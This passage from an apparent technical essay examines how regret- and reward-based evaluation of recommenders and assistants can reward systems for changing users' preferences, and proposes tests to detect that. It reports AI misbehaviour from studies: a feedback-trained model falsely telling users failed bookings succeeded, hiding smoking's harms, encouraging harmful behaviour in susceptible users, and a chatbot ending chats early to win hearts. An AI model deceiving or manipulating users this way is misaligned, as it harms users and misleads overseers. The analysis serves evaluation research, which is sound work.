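Scoring by reward favours the second viewer, who is delighted by almost anything. Regret is the same for the first two viewers, for the same reason that a generous reward function had no advantage in the gridworld. Scoring by regret therefore removes the incentive to make people like every film more by the same amount. It leaves the incentive to change which film they like most. It also leaves the incentive to shrink the differences between films, because halving every utility halves the regret.

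The bored viewer has the lowest reward in the table but a perfect regret score. In general, reward is best for users who are highly pleased, while regret is best for users who have little at stake.

Carroll and colleagues describe a case in which using regret instead of reward helps. In a version of the cooking game Overcooked, a robot and a person make soup together. Each finished dish scores 25 points and requires three deliveries of onions and one of a plate. The person enjoys some jobs more than others, and doing a job makes them like it more. Someone who cares only about plates gets 1 extra point per dish from delivering them, whereas someone who cares only about onions gets 3. A robot that maximises reward, whether judged by the person's final preferences or by those held at each moment, has a reason to block the plates until the person gives up and learns to like onions. A robot that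 minimises regret has no such reason, because a plate-lover who delivers the plates already has the best result their preferences allow.

### Final reward and the conspiracy example

Written out for H rounds, the final reward of Carroll and colleagues is

final reward = sum over t from 0 to H − 1 of R(aₜ; θ_H)

and the system chooses the policy with the highest expected total. They consider this similar to the usual way of training language models on human preferences, because people compare the model's responses after reading them and may already have been influenced.

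In their main example, a system can show conspiracy content to a man called Bob or do nothing. The content turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. His evaluations depend on which state he is in:

| Bob's state | Do nothing | Show conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced | −100 | 100 |

Under the final reward, influencing Bob scores 100 after one round, because he is by then a conspiracy theorist who values what the system did that highly. Doing nothing would have scored 10.

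When the same example is scored by regret, influencing Bob and doing nothing tie, so the system has no reason to prefer either. If it always shows conspiracy content, its regret is zero because it has done the best thing possible by the influenced Bob's standards. If it does nothing, its regret is also zero, this time by the natural Bob's standards.

A small mistake breaks the tie, and self-scored regret then penalises the system for letting the user recover. Suppose the system accidentally shows Bob conspiracy content in the first of ten rounds. If it then leaves him alone, he returns to his natural state and judges the mistake to have caused a regret of 10 + 100 = 110. If it keeps showing him conspiracy content for the remaining nine rounds, the regret is zero.

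Always going by the natural preferences is too simple a fix, as Carroll and colleagues show with a second example. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want to be nudged, but once energised she is glad of it and would want the nudge again. The payoffs are identical to Bob's. Many people would side with the energised Diana and the natural Bob, but no rule based only on the payoffs can do both.

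Carroll and colleagues also answer the objection that the payoffs are rigged. According to this objection, if Bob really hated the idea of becoming a conspiracy theorist, he would report something far worse than −100 when many rounds remained. They reply that the influenced Bob could raise his own numbers in response, and the two would escalate without end. Neither set of numbers is obviously on the right scale for comparing the two.

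### Scoring each round by the preferences then held

The obvious alternative is the real-time reward:

real-time reward = sum over t from 0 to H − 1 of R(aₜ; θₜ)

Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method that maximises total reward, already score each moment by the user's current preferences when they count clicks as they occur. They cite a 2022 recommender simulation to support the concern that such systems will influence users. Under this scoring, Bob in the conspiracy example judges the first exposure while he still dislikes it, so influencing him lowers the score at first.

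| Rounds | Do nothing, either reward | Always influence, real-time reward | Always influence, final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | 200 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 | 300 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 | 1,000 |

From the third round onwards, influencing Bob makes up for the initial loss. Real-time regret does better here because the first exposure adds 110 and each later one adds nothing, so influencing Bob always has a total regret of 110, compared with zero for doing nothing.

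That protection holds only if the system can already satisfy the natural Bob perfectly. If some regret recurs every round, changing him once can still lower the total. In the logit example, raising the viewer's decisiveness from 1 to 4 reduces regret by 0.251 per evening. If making the change adds 1.0 of regret, four later evenings offset it.

Carroll and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for real-time reward. The theorem covers finite, deterministic settings with two reward functions, where a single influence action switches the person permanently from the first to the second. Suppose the best long-run average reward attainable after the switch exceeds, by some positive margin, the best attainable without it. Then, if the horizon is long enough, every optimal policy influences the person. The cost of switching is fixed but the gain accumulates, so the gain eventually wins. (Bob's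 case falls outside the theorem because he can switch back, though the arithmetic is similar.)

A short horizon prevents the system from collecting these delayed gains, but it also makes the system ignore delayed harm. In the clickbait example, clickbait earns more engagement than ordinary news at first, then leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations. A system that looks one step ahead chooses clickbait, while one with a longer horizon accounts for the lost trust and avoids it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. The final reward also gives the right answer here, because the disillusioned user prefers news, so an objective that is dangerous for Bob can be sensible for a news reader.

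Influence can stop being worthwhile as the horizon grows. In one of the paper's constructed cases, doing nothing earns 1 per round. A policy of influence earns −10 in each of the first two rounds and 9 in the third, with the reward falling by 1 each round after that. Influence earns more in total only for horizons of 6 to 15 rounds, so a developer who tested only horizons of 5 and 16 rounds would miss the incentive to influence the user.

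### Bandits built to shape preferences

In the examples so far, changing the user was a side effect of trying to score well. In *Influencing Bandits* (Nadkarni, Manjunath and Moharir, 2024), it is the goal. A bandit is a system that repeatedly picks one of several options and learns from the response. The paper's bandit serves a population in which some users favour option 1 and others option 2, and it tries to increase the share who favour option 1. The population shifts towards the option a user is shown if the user likes it, and towards the other option if they don't.

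Regret here is the expected increase in supporters of option 1 under the best shaping policy minus the expected increase under the policy being tested, so low regret means the system is good at changing people.

The best policy sometimes shows users the option they like less. Suppose each group likes its favourite option 60 percent of the time and the other option 30 percent of the time. If the system shows option 1 to its supporters, there is a 60 percent chance of a shift towards option 1. If it shows them option 2, they dislike it 70 percent of the time, which makes a shift towards option 1 more likely. By Nadkarni and colleagues' formula, the share of users favouring option 1 approaches 57 percent under the best policy, compared with 50 percent if everyone gets their favourite. Giving everyone their favourite therefore has positive regret, because the best policy, which has zero regret,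 shows option 2 to the supporters of option 1.

The work is purely mathematical, and real opinions might not respond to bad recommendations in this way. But it shows that "low regret" means little unless the reader knows which quantity the evaluator subtracted from which.

### Reporting, selection and training

Self-scored regret puts pressure on the assistant only when somebody acts on the score. If an evaluator computes it once, after the tenth film, the number may mislead readers, but the assistant has already made its choices.

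A company that compares ten assistants and releases the one with the lowest score will favour any that happen to change their users. This pressure is limited because the company can only pick among behaviours the ten assistants already have, but it builds up if each winner becomes the starting point for the next ten. Training applies much more pressure, since it repeatedly adjusts the system towards lower scores and can find behaviours that nobody designed.

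In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used one score at Meta both to evaluate a chatbot and to train it. The score is a model's prediction of whether a user will react to a message with a heart emoji, rather than a measure of regret. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none directly optimised for hearts, the average prediction had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. They propose using the score to block releases that would please users less, alongside checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety. They also trained on it for about 10,000 steps with batches of 128, keeping the best of four candidate replies to each prompt. Choosing a release from ten versions is one selection, while the training involved roughly a million, although the score shared these with other objectives and a penalty limited how far the model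 could drift.

Training on single replies credits each reply only with the user's immediate reaction, but selecting a model through a live comparison that runs for weeks also counts how earlier replies changed the users. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) uses an invented example to show how this can reward the wrong system. Two models each help 100 people write emails. Both succeed with 90 percent of routine requests, but the newer model succeeds with 70 percent of difficult ones and the older with only 30 percent. The newer model's first replies are also more often excellent, which encourages people to bring it harder tasks.

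| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Success in the first round | 90% | 90% |
| Second-round requests, routine / difficult | 80 / 10 | 10 / 80 |
| Success in the second round | 83.3% | 72.2% |
| Average of the two rounds | 86.7% | 81.1% |

A company that chose by average score would keep the older model, whose users have learned not to ask for much. Li points out that a model can raise its score this way, by steering users towards easier requests. The remedy is to report the mix of requests and the success rate for each type. In the example, this would show that the newer model is better. Users here change which tasks they attempt, which may or may not reflect a change in what they want.

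### Evidence from systems trained on user feedback

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran an early experiment on language models, reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained for safety, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played all the users and supplied the ratings. Within a few rounds, the model had learned harmful ways to get better ratings.

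The closest example of changing what a user wants was a booking assistant whose booking tool always failed. Users rated it badly if it admitted the error, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In some conversations it also cast doubt on whether the user should travel at all, since a user who decides to stay at home no longer wants the booking that the assistant can't provide. In another setting, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, because users who went ahead had a good experience and gave higher ratings afterwards.

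In other results, the model finds susceptible people without changing anyone. In simulated therapy conversations, it encouraged harmful behaviour in users who would reward it for doing so. When only 2 percent of users were like this, it learned to recognise them and behaved well with the rest. The retrained models often did no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the set-up in which harmful actions lead to good experiences is unrealistic, and claim only that some minority of real users might give feedback like this.

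Researchers still rely on simulated users. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) compares recommendation policies over ten turns with a simulated user whose interests depend on their history. Changing old five-star ratings to one star sharply reduced the simulated user's interest in related items. This is sensible, but it also means that what a policy shows early could affect the rewards it can earn later.

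Results from simulated users may not carry over to people. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared simulated users with real ones and found that the simulated users were more sycophantic and more alike, and that their feedback developed differently over several turns. *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (2026) found that a simulated user's activity-level traits also distort its preference judgements. These errors could make steering look easier or harder than it is.

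Evidence also suggests that preference training isn't responsible for everything that looks like steering. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models for sycophancy at each stage of training, using three benchmarks. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate curated answers, sycophancy had already reached at least 92 percent of its level after preference training. Preference training raised it in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a flattering model learned to flatter from user approval. But the study measured the models' answers without involving users, and its preference data were collected in advance, so it didn't test what happens when a company keeps training on its own users' reactions.

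Companies train on such reactions. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a deployed video recommender trained directly on user feedback. In a live test, this training increased watch time by 0.61 percent, compared with 0.54 percent for training on a learned reward model. The report's justification is that feedback signals "directly reflect real user preferences". That is reasonable as a claim about preferences at the moment of viewing, but earlier recommendations may have produced those preferences.

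The heart-emoji study by Han and colleagues gives the most detailed results from real users. They randomly assigned users to three versions of Meta's chatbot, which differed only in how heavily their training weighted predicted hearts. Each version received at least a million prompts.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts from users | Replies containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
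|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% | – |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

Users tend to send hearts at the end of a conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to receive one. The model learned to say goodbye, sometimes repeatedly to a user who hadn't finished. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Hearts are rare, so the 28 percent increase is a rise from about 0.1 percent of messages to 0.128 percent.

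This is good evidence that training on user approval changes how a system behaves towards people, and that approval can rise while helpfulness falls. It doesn't show that people's preferences changed, because someone whose preferences stayed the same can still give a heart to a cheerful goodbye. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) measured shifts in people's beliefs across 1,035 conversations with language models, but they studied hidden incentives rather than training on feedback. To detect steering in the Meta experiment, the researchers would have had to ask users in all three groups, before and after the test, what they wanted from a chatbot.

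## Checking whether users were understood or changed

Four tests can help an evaluator find out whether a system with low regret understood its users or changed them. In the order an evaluator would run them, they check whether:

- the inferred utility predicts choices that the system never saw
- people's answers to independent questions changed
- those answers changed more than the answers of a randomly chosen group without the system
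- people's preferences became narrower or more consistent.

The analysis can wait until the interaction is over, but the independent questions have to start before the first recommendation.

Suppose a film assistant has many viewers of each of the kinds below and, except with those it misreads, keeps up with their tastes. With perfect measurements, the tests would come out like this:

| Kind of viewer | Held-out choices | Answers before and after | Difference from the group without the assistant | Consistency |
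|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread by the assistant | Poorly predicted | Same | None | Same |
| Changed by friends or fashion | Well predicted | Different | None | Same |
| Converted by the recommendations | Well predicted | Different | Yes | Same |
| Made more decisive by the recommendations | Better predicted than before | Same ranking | In consistency only | Higher |

Real measurements are less tidy because people's answers depend partly on how someone asks.

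### Predicting held-out choices

The evaluator withholds some of the person's choices from the system, then counts how many the final inferred utility predicts. These choices should be between randomly selected options, like the later comparisons in the transplant study, not only between the kinds of film the assistant has shown.

This test detects estimation error, but it does not detect when a user has been thoroughly steered, because the assistant's predictions will be correct as long as it has inferred the user's new taste.

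Steering can even improve prediction accuracy. In the earlier logit example, the best prediction is always that the viewer will pick the better film, and its accuracy rises from 73.1 to 98.2 percent only because the viewer becomes more decisive.

To guard against this, the evaluator can ask some questions twice and see how often people repeat their own answers. If p is the probability of picking the better film, and the two answers are independent, then

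self-agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Self-agreement is 60.7 percent for the less decisive viewer and 96.5 percent for the more decisive one. If accuracy and self-agreement rise together, the viewer may simply have become easier to predict.

### Asking the same questions before and after

For the second test, the evaluator asks each person the same questions before the first recommendation and after the last. The system must not help choose or word the questions or collect the answers. The evaluator compares the two sets of answers to detect preference change, then compares the later set with the inferred utility to detect estimation error. Neither comparison can identify what caused a change.

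More basically, a question can create the preference it is meant to record. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. They asked each student whether they would buy each product for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay, knowing that a random draw could make either answer binding. Students with numbers above the median offered 57 to 107 percent more than those below it. For the keyboard, the fifth of students with the highest numbers offered $56 on average, while the fifth with the lowest offered $16.

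The answers were nevertheless orderly, since nearly all the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball and the better wine above the ordinary one. Ariely and colleagues suggest that people often have only a range of acceptable prices. If the price in the first question falls inside that range, they answer somehow and then keep their later answers consistent with that one. For example, someone who has agreed to pay $25 for an ordinary wine will price a rare one higher.

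The arbitrary number affects regret because it changed the gaps in value between products as well as the value students put on each one. Students with the lowest numbers valued the keyboard $7.45 more than the trackball, and those with the highest numbers valued it $29.46 more. By these valuations, giving a student the trackball instead of the keyboard causes about four times as much regret in the second group.

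Lack of experience with a product doesn't fully explain the effect. Ariely and colleagues played an unpleasant high-pitched sound to 132 people at MIT, then asked some whether they would hear it again for 10 cents and others whether they would for 50 cents. Everyone then named the payment they would require for sounds of 10, 30 and 60 seconds, three times each. People first asked about 50 cents demanded 59.6 cents on average, while those first asked about 10 cents demanded 39.8 cents. Both groups asked for more money for longer sounds, and the difference between the groups persisted through all nine rounds.

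The first question seems to matter most. In another of their experiments, 44 students heard three different sounds and considered a different price for each. Students who considered 10, 50 and then 90 cents asked for 45.3 cents for the third sound. Those who considered the same prices in reverse order asked for 63.1 cents, although the last price they had considered was only 10 cents.

A preference learner that chooses its own opening question could therefore influence all the later answers, which would still be consistent enough to pass a held-out test. The evaluator's questionnaire could have the same effect. As a precaution, the evaluator can randomly split the users into two halves and give each half different opening questions. If the halves still disagree by the end, the questionnaire hasn't measured a settled preference. Users may not always have one. In *Tom Sawyer and the Construction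 of Value*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec report that people sometimes have no prior sense of whether an experience is good or bad, even after sampling it.

### Displayed ratings as anchors

Many recommenders display a predicted rating beside each item. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues found in *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (2013) that this prediction can shift the user's own rating towards it. The detailed results below come from their earlier workshop paper, *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects* (2011).

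In the first of three experiments, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom and rated it out of 5. Some read a made-up prediction from a recommender that they would give it 4.5, and others read a made-up prediction of 1.5.

| Prediction shown | Average rating |
|---|---|
| 4.5, before watching | 3.48 |
| 4.5, after watching | 3.43 |
| None | 3.22 |
| 1.5, after watching | 2.88 |
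| 1.5, before watching | 2.78 |

Among people who saw a prediction before watching, the high and low groups' ratings differed by 0.71 standard deviations. Since a prediction shown after the episode had much the same effect, predictions probably changed how people rated their experience rather than how much they enjoyed the episode. When the experimenters said the recommender was at an early stage of development, the difference fell to 0.16 standard deviations and was no longer statistically significant.

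The second experiment used a working recommender with 197 people. The researchers raised some of its predictions by 1.5 points and lowered others by the same amount, which produced a difference of 0.53 standard deviations. Unaltered predictions had no detectable effect. In the third experiment, 61 people rated jokes, and their ratings moved by an average of 0.35 points for each point the researchers altered a prediction.

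If a recommender's unintended mistakes shift ratings in the same way, displaying its predictions makes it look more accurate. Suppose it predicts a 4 for a film that the viewer would otherwise rate 3. After seeing the prediction, the viewer rates the film 3.35, so the measured error is 0.65 instead of 1. Adomavicius and colleagues include this distortion among the problems biased ratings can cause. They later studied different rating displays in *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* (2019), but an evaluator can simply collect ratings without showing predictions.

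These experiments show that a system could appear to have steered or understood people merely because of what was on the screen when they answered. The experiments measured ratings right after viewing, so they don't show that anyone's taste changed for longer than that.

### Apparent changes caused by choices

Even an independent questionnaire can show a change in preferences when none has occurred. To study whether choosing an item makes people like it more, psychologists have long asked participants to rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated similarly, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating tends to rise and the rejected item's tends to fall. Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, pointed out that this would happen even if choosing had no effect, because ratings are imprecise and the choice is further evidence of what the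 person preferred all along.

For example, suppose a viewer's utility is 0.6 for a comedy and 0.4 for a drama, and each rating is equally likely to be 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low. The researcher selects this pair because the first ratings tie at 0.5, which can happen only if the comedy's rating is too low and the drama's is too high. The viewer then chooses the comedy, which they preferred from the start. When they rate the films again, the expected ratings are 0.6 and 0.4. The viewer's utilities seem to have moved 0.2 apart, although they haven't changed.

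The control condition is a second group that rates the items twice before choosing. The researcher sorts these ratings by the choices people go on to make. Choosing an item can't have caused any movement towards it in this group, because the choice comes afterwards. In the example, this movement would also be 0.2, and subtracting it from the first group's 0.2 leaves no effect.

In their meta-analysis *Choice Changes Preferences, Not Merely Reflects Them*, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) combined experiments that avoid the artefact and still found an effect. Choosing therefore seems to change preferences, but a simple before-and-after comparison exaggerates the change.

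An evaluator of a film assistant could make the same mistake by looking only at viewers who chose documentaries in the final week. This group would include disproportionately many people whose first ratings understated how much they liked documentaries, so the group's average rating would later rise. The evaluator can avoid this by analysing everyone who started.

### Comparing users with people who lack the system

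To find out whether the system caused a change, the evaluator can give it to a randomly chosen half of a group of volunteers and question both halves at the same times:

effect of the system = average change among users − average change among non-users

If documentaries rise from 3.0 to 3.8 among users and from 3.0 to 3.3 among the others, the estimated effect is 0.5. The subtraction also removes any effect that the questionnaire has on both halves equally. (If the evaluator can't withhold the system from anyone, simulated users can stand in for the second half, with errors of their own.)

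Changes in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. This test also can't establish whether people would welcome the change, and it underestimates the effect if users pass their new tastes on to friends in the other half.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations*, used random assignment to check whether people's preferences stay fixed while they receive recommendations. Standard bandit algorithms rely on preferences staying fixed, and their regret is measured against always choosing the option with the highest average reward. Liu and colleagues had online workers read 50 comics, ten from each of five series, and rate each one from 1 to 9. The task took less than half an hour.

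One group of 40 people cycled through the five series, reading one comic from each in turn. Another group of 38 read all ten comics from one series before starting the next. Both groups read the same comics, so if preferences were fixed, each series should have had about the same average rating in both groups. The table shows how much higher the ratings were in the group that cycled through the series.

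| Series | Everyone | Daily comic readers | Less frequent readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political, liberal | +0.57 | −0.66 | +1.48 |
| Political, conservative | +0.45 | −0.69 | +1.27 |
| Family | +0.29 | −0.39 | +0.78 |
| Gag | +0.13 | −0.56 | +0.64 |
| Office | +0.05 | −0.65 | +0.55 |

The overall differences were statistically significant for the first three series. Less frequent readers liked variety, or tired of repetition, while daily readers gave higher ratings when each series came in a block. Most of this would not show up in averages across all readers, especially for the office comics.

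This is evidence against fixed preferences, but the sizes of the effects are uncertain. Only 33 of the participants were daily readers, and the experiment had no ratings from before the first comic, so part of the difference between the groups may be due to chance differences in who was assigned to each. Liu and colleagues calculated their confidence intervals by resampling individual ratings instead of people, which probably makes the intervals too narrow. They acknowledge that reading 50 comics in one sitting is unusual and may have caused boredom. They chose comics partly because few people have strong feelings about them, so the effects may be smaller for music. Both groups followed a fixed sequence, so the experiment measures the effect of the order of recommendations, not of having a recommender.

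Other participants in the study read comics chosen by learning algorithms, and everyone answered a survey at the end. The results suggest that an evaluator shouldn't rely on asking users whether a system understood them. Of the people who cycled through the series, 77.5 percent said the sequence had captured their preferences well, even though it ignored their ratings. The figures for two algorithms that learned from ratings were 75.0 and 72.7 percent. These groups were small, and Liu and colleagues describe this part of the analysis as exploratory.

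People's memories of what they liked were also unreliable. Participants in every group were right at least 90 percent of the time on average about whether they had read a particular comic, but the group averages fell to between 58 and 77 percent for whether they had rated a comic 5 or higher. An evaluator who has no record from the start therefore can't rely on asking people later what they used to want.

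Liu and colleagues conclude that if preferences evolve, regret should compare the system with a policy that adapts to them rather than with the single best option. For example, less frequent readers may enjoy a mixture of comics more than only their favourite series. A benchmark that always showed the favourite would not account for this.

### Whether preferences became narrower or more consistent

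The evaluator can also use the before-and-after answers to check whether the spread of ratings has changed. If each person's ratings have moved closer together, people may care less about which option they get. If different people's ratings have become more alike, the system may be making their tastes uniform. To measure consistency, the evaluator can count how often people give the same answer when asked again, and how often they contradict themselves, for example by preferring thrillers to comedies, comedies to documentaries and documentaries to thrillers.

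A rise in consistency may be a good sign. According to the economist Charles Plott's discovered preference hypothesis (1996), people have stable underlying preferences but need practice, feedback and real incentives to find out what they are, so their choices look erratic at first and settle down later. The viewer in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' example, who settles on thrillers after exploring, fits this description, and an assistant that helped them discover that preference would deserve credit.

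In *Do Anomalies Disappear in Repeated Markets?*, Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2003) found that people in repeated auctions tended to move their bids towards the prices they had seen in earlier rounds. If market prices can shape valuations, people may become more consistent without learning anything about what they wanted beforehand.

To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter can randomly assign people to groups with different starting points. If people are discovering stable preferences, the groups' averages should converge as they gain experience. If experience is shaping their preferences, each group may settle near its own starting point.

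Ariely and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind with 53 students, whom they divided into eight small markets. The students bid to be paid for listening to the unpleasant sound. In each round, the three lowest bidders heard the sound and received the fourth-lowest bid. Before bidding, students in some markets considered whether they would hear the sound again for 10 cents, and students in the others considered whether they would do so for a dollar.

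Over nine rounds, bids became more alike within seven of the eight markets. But the two sets of markets didn't converge with each other. For the 60-second sound, bids averaged 67 cents where students had first considered 10 cents, and $2.11 where they had first considered a dollar. Within a single market, the convergence would have looked like people discovering what the sound was worth to them.

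The experiment lasted only about 25 minutes and used a very odd product, so longer experience might have brought the markets' prices together. Some other results also suggest that people had some kind of stable preferences. When 90 students used their social security numbers as the opening price for longer sounds, those with higher numbers demanded $5.76 on average and those with lower numbers $3.55. But the starting number had no detectable effect on how the students ranked the sound among other annoyances, such as missing a bus or having a blood test.

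People's trade-offs between two experiences were less stable. Ariely and colleagues asked 59 people to choose between listening to the sound and drinking a mixture of Gatorade and vinegar. Those who had first considered one minute of the sound were willing to endure up to 82 seconds of it on average to avoid the drink, while those who had first considered three minutes would endure 162 seconds. This complicates the use of regret, because people may know which of two things they prefer without having a settled view of how much they prefer it.

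An evaluator could apply the same design to a film assistant by randomly assigning users to versions that open with different films. If both groups become more consistent but end up with different favourites, the opening films have probably shaped their tastes. If the groups end up with similar tastes, the assistant may have helped users discover what they already liked, although both versions could also have steered them in the same direction.

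### Separating clearer expression from changed preferences

People can also become more consistent by expressing the same preferences more clearly. An evaluator normally sees only their choices, so this is hard to distinguish from a change in the preferences themselves. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, avoided this problem by telling people what to value.

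Their participants learned the scoring rules of a delivery game. A vehicle loses 1 point for each move on an ordinary road and 2 on brick, gains 1 for a coin, gains 50 for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep. The participants then chose between pairs of short routes, most of them three moves long. Those choices were the input to a learning algorithm meant to recover the scoring rules.

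Such an algorithm has to assume something about how people judge routes. It might assume that they add up the points collected along the way, called the partial return, or that they judge by regret, measured here against the best available play. A vehicle that collects a coin while driving away from its destination may do well by partial return but badly by regret.

The researchers trained one group to judge by partial return and another by regret, and compared both with an untrained group. Each group had ten people after exclusions, and each person judged 50 pairs. Each trained group's choices fit its assigned model significantly better than the untrained group's choices did.

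Because the researchers set the scoring rules, they knew what each model predicted for every pair without inferring anyone's preferences. All three groups learned the same rules, so the better fit is evidence that training changed how people turned those rules into choices. With real tastes, the same improvement could mean either that people learned a new way of judging or that their preferences changed.

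Because the game's rules were known, the researchers could also check whether the choices had become more informative. They used the choices to learn a reward function, then measured how well an agent that followed it would score in the original game. Training people to judge by regret improved the results, while training them to judge by partial return made the results worse, even though it made their choices fit the model better. The experiment shows that people can conform more closely to a system's assumptions while the system learns less about what they value. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute the worse results to the difficulty of identifying a reward function from partial returns.

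Rewording the question had smaller effects. With nine people in each group, replacing "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" shifted choices significantly towards partial return. A question about "better decision-making" didn't shift them significantly towards regret. In a version of the game where tunnels moved the vehicle at random, another question moved people towards a model it wasn't designed to promote. An evaluator who asks questions before and after should therefore use the same wording both times.

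Separating people's preferences from how they express them depends on participants having understood and adopted the assigned rules. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues excluded people who failed checks of comprehension and attention. In the training experiment, they removed 9 of 19 people from each of the untrained and partial-return groups, but 1 of 11 from the regret group. Learning about regret may have helped people understand the game. The researchers considered whether their interventions had merely taught people the scoring rules better, and report that their full results don't support this explanation.

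An evaluator could test a film assistant in a similar way by giving volunteers a made-up taste, such as 10 points for each documentary and 3 for each thriller, and asking them to act on it. If the assistant's inferred utility differs from those points, the evaluator can see the error directly. But volunteers acting out a taste may be much harder to convert than people watching films for themselves, so this test wouldn't replace comparing real users with people who don't have the assistant.

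## Scoring against preferences recorded at the start

If a system can change the preferences used to measure its regret, an evaluator can record those preferences before the system acts and judge every later choice against that record. This applies the initial reward that Carroll and colleagues define to regret. It stops the system from lowering its score by changing the preferences it is scored against, but the system may still have reasons to change the person, or to stop them from changing.

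### Making and using the record

The evaluator collects the answers with an independent questionnaire, as in the before-and-after comparison, because an opening question can shift all later answers. The questions should cover the whole catalogue, not just the films the system is likely to show. The evaluator turns the answers into a utility function and stores it, with the raw answers and the date, somewhere the system can't write to.

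The evaluator should choose the method for turning answers into utilities before seeing any results, because different methods give different regrets for the same answers, as in the logit example.

Evaluators must separately decide whether to let the system read the record. A system with access may achieve low regret only because it followed the stated preferences. Without access, it has to infer them, so its score also partly reflects how well it learns.

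Write û₀(a) for the recorded utility of option a. Then

regret against the initial record = sum over all evenings of [ max û₀ − û₀(aₜ) ]

where max û₀ is the highest recorded utility among the films available that evening. The record is only an estimate of u₀, the utility the viewer really held at the start. If no film's recorded utility is wrong by more than δ, the bound derived earlier applies, and each evening's regret is within 2δ of the regret under u₀.

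### What a fixed record prevents

Consider again the viewer who starts out valuing documentaries at 1.0 and thrillers at 0.3, and whose assistant shows ten thrillers.

| What happens to the viewer | Regret by final preferences | Regret against the initial record |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Comes to prefer thrillers | 0 | 7.0 |
| Stops caring much about films | 0.3 | 7.0 |

When the assistant chooses every film itself, the viewer's later tastes don't appear in the formula, so the assistant gains nothing by changing them.

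Viewers usually help choose what they watch, however. In the earlier example, where the viewer picks one of two films each evening, making the viewer more decisive lowers regret against the initial record by as much as it lowers regret against the inferred utility, because the viewer's picks determine which films are scored. A fixed record removes the reward for changing the preferences used for scoring, but the system can still lower its regret by changing how the person behaves.

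### The writer's example

Carroll and colleagues show that a fixed reference can even reward a system for giving someone preferences opposed to the recorded ones. In their example, adapted from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will dislike being one.

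Each step of that life is worth −10 by the preferences he holds as a poet. Suppose each step is worth 5 by his original preferences, and a life without poetry is worth 0 by either set. The table covers ten steps and leaves out the moment he changes.

| Assistant's policy | Regret against the initial record | Regret by the preferences Derek then holds |
|---|---|---|
| Leave him alone | 50 | 50 |
| Make him a poet and keep him one | 0 | 100 |

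The second policy scores higher by the preferences recorded at the start. It would do so by the same margin even if the man living the poet's life valued it at −1,000 per step, because the sum excludes his later preferences. Carroll and colleagues conclude that a policy can be optimal by the initial preferences and arbitrarily bad by the preferences the person holds while it runs.

In this example, Derek's new dislike of poetry is a side effect of giving him what he wanted, and the assistant gains nothing from it. In another example, which the paper describes as rather implausible, changing the preference is how the assistant gives the user what he wanted. Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day, but he always drinks one unit less than his target, so he drinks one. The assistant can make him anxious about dehydration until his target is three. He then drinks two, as he originally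 wanted, so his disappointment by the original standard goes from −1 to 0. By his new, anxious standard, the same two units are worth −5.

Scoring against the initial preferences also gives a bad result in the earlier clickbait example, because the system scores best by showing clickbait every time, even after the user would rather have the news.

### Lock-in

Scoring against a fixed record also penalises a system for responding to what a person has learned. Suppose a student starts a literature course valuing adventure stories at 1.0 and difficult modern novels at 0.2. One tutoring system assigns three adventure stories and then seven modern novels. By the end, the student values the novels at 1.0 and adventure stories at 0.6, and can explain why. Another system would have assigned ten adventure stories and left the student's taste unchanged.

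| Tutor | Regret against the initial record | Regret by the taste acquired on the first course |
|---|---|---|
| Three adventure stories, seven novels | 5.6 | 1.2 |
| Ten adventure stories | 0 | 4.0 |

The good tutor gets the worse score against the preferences recorded at the start, and a longer course would make its score even worse. A company that selected tutors by this score would end up with tutors that don't teach anyone to like new things.

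Lock-in means holding a person to their initial preferences even after they would have revised them. Carroll and colleagues take the term from discussions of advanced AI fixing the values of whole societies in place, and apply it to one person using one system. They imagine a therapy chatbot trained on a user's initial preferences. If the user starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot may encourage those patterns, even though the user would later have questioned them.

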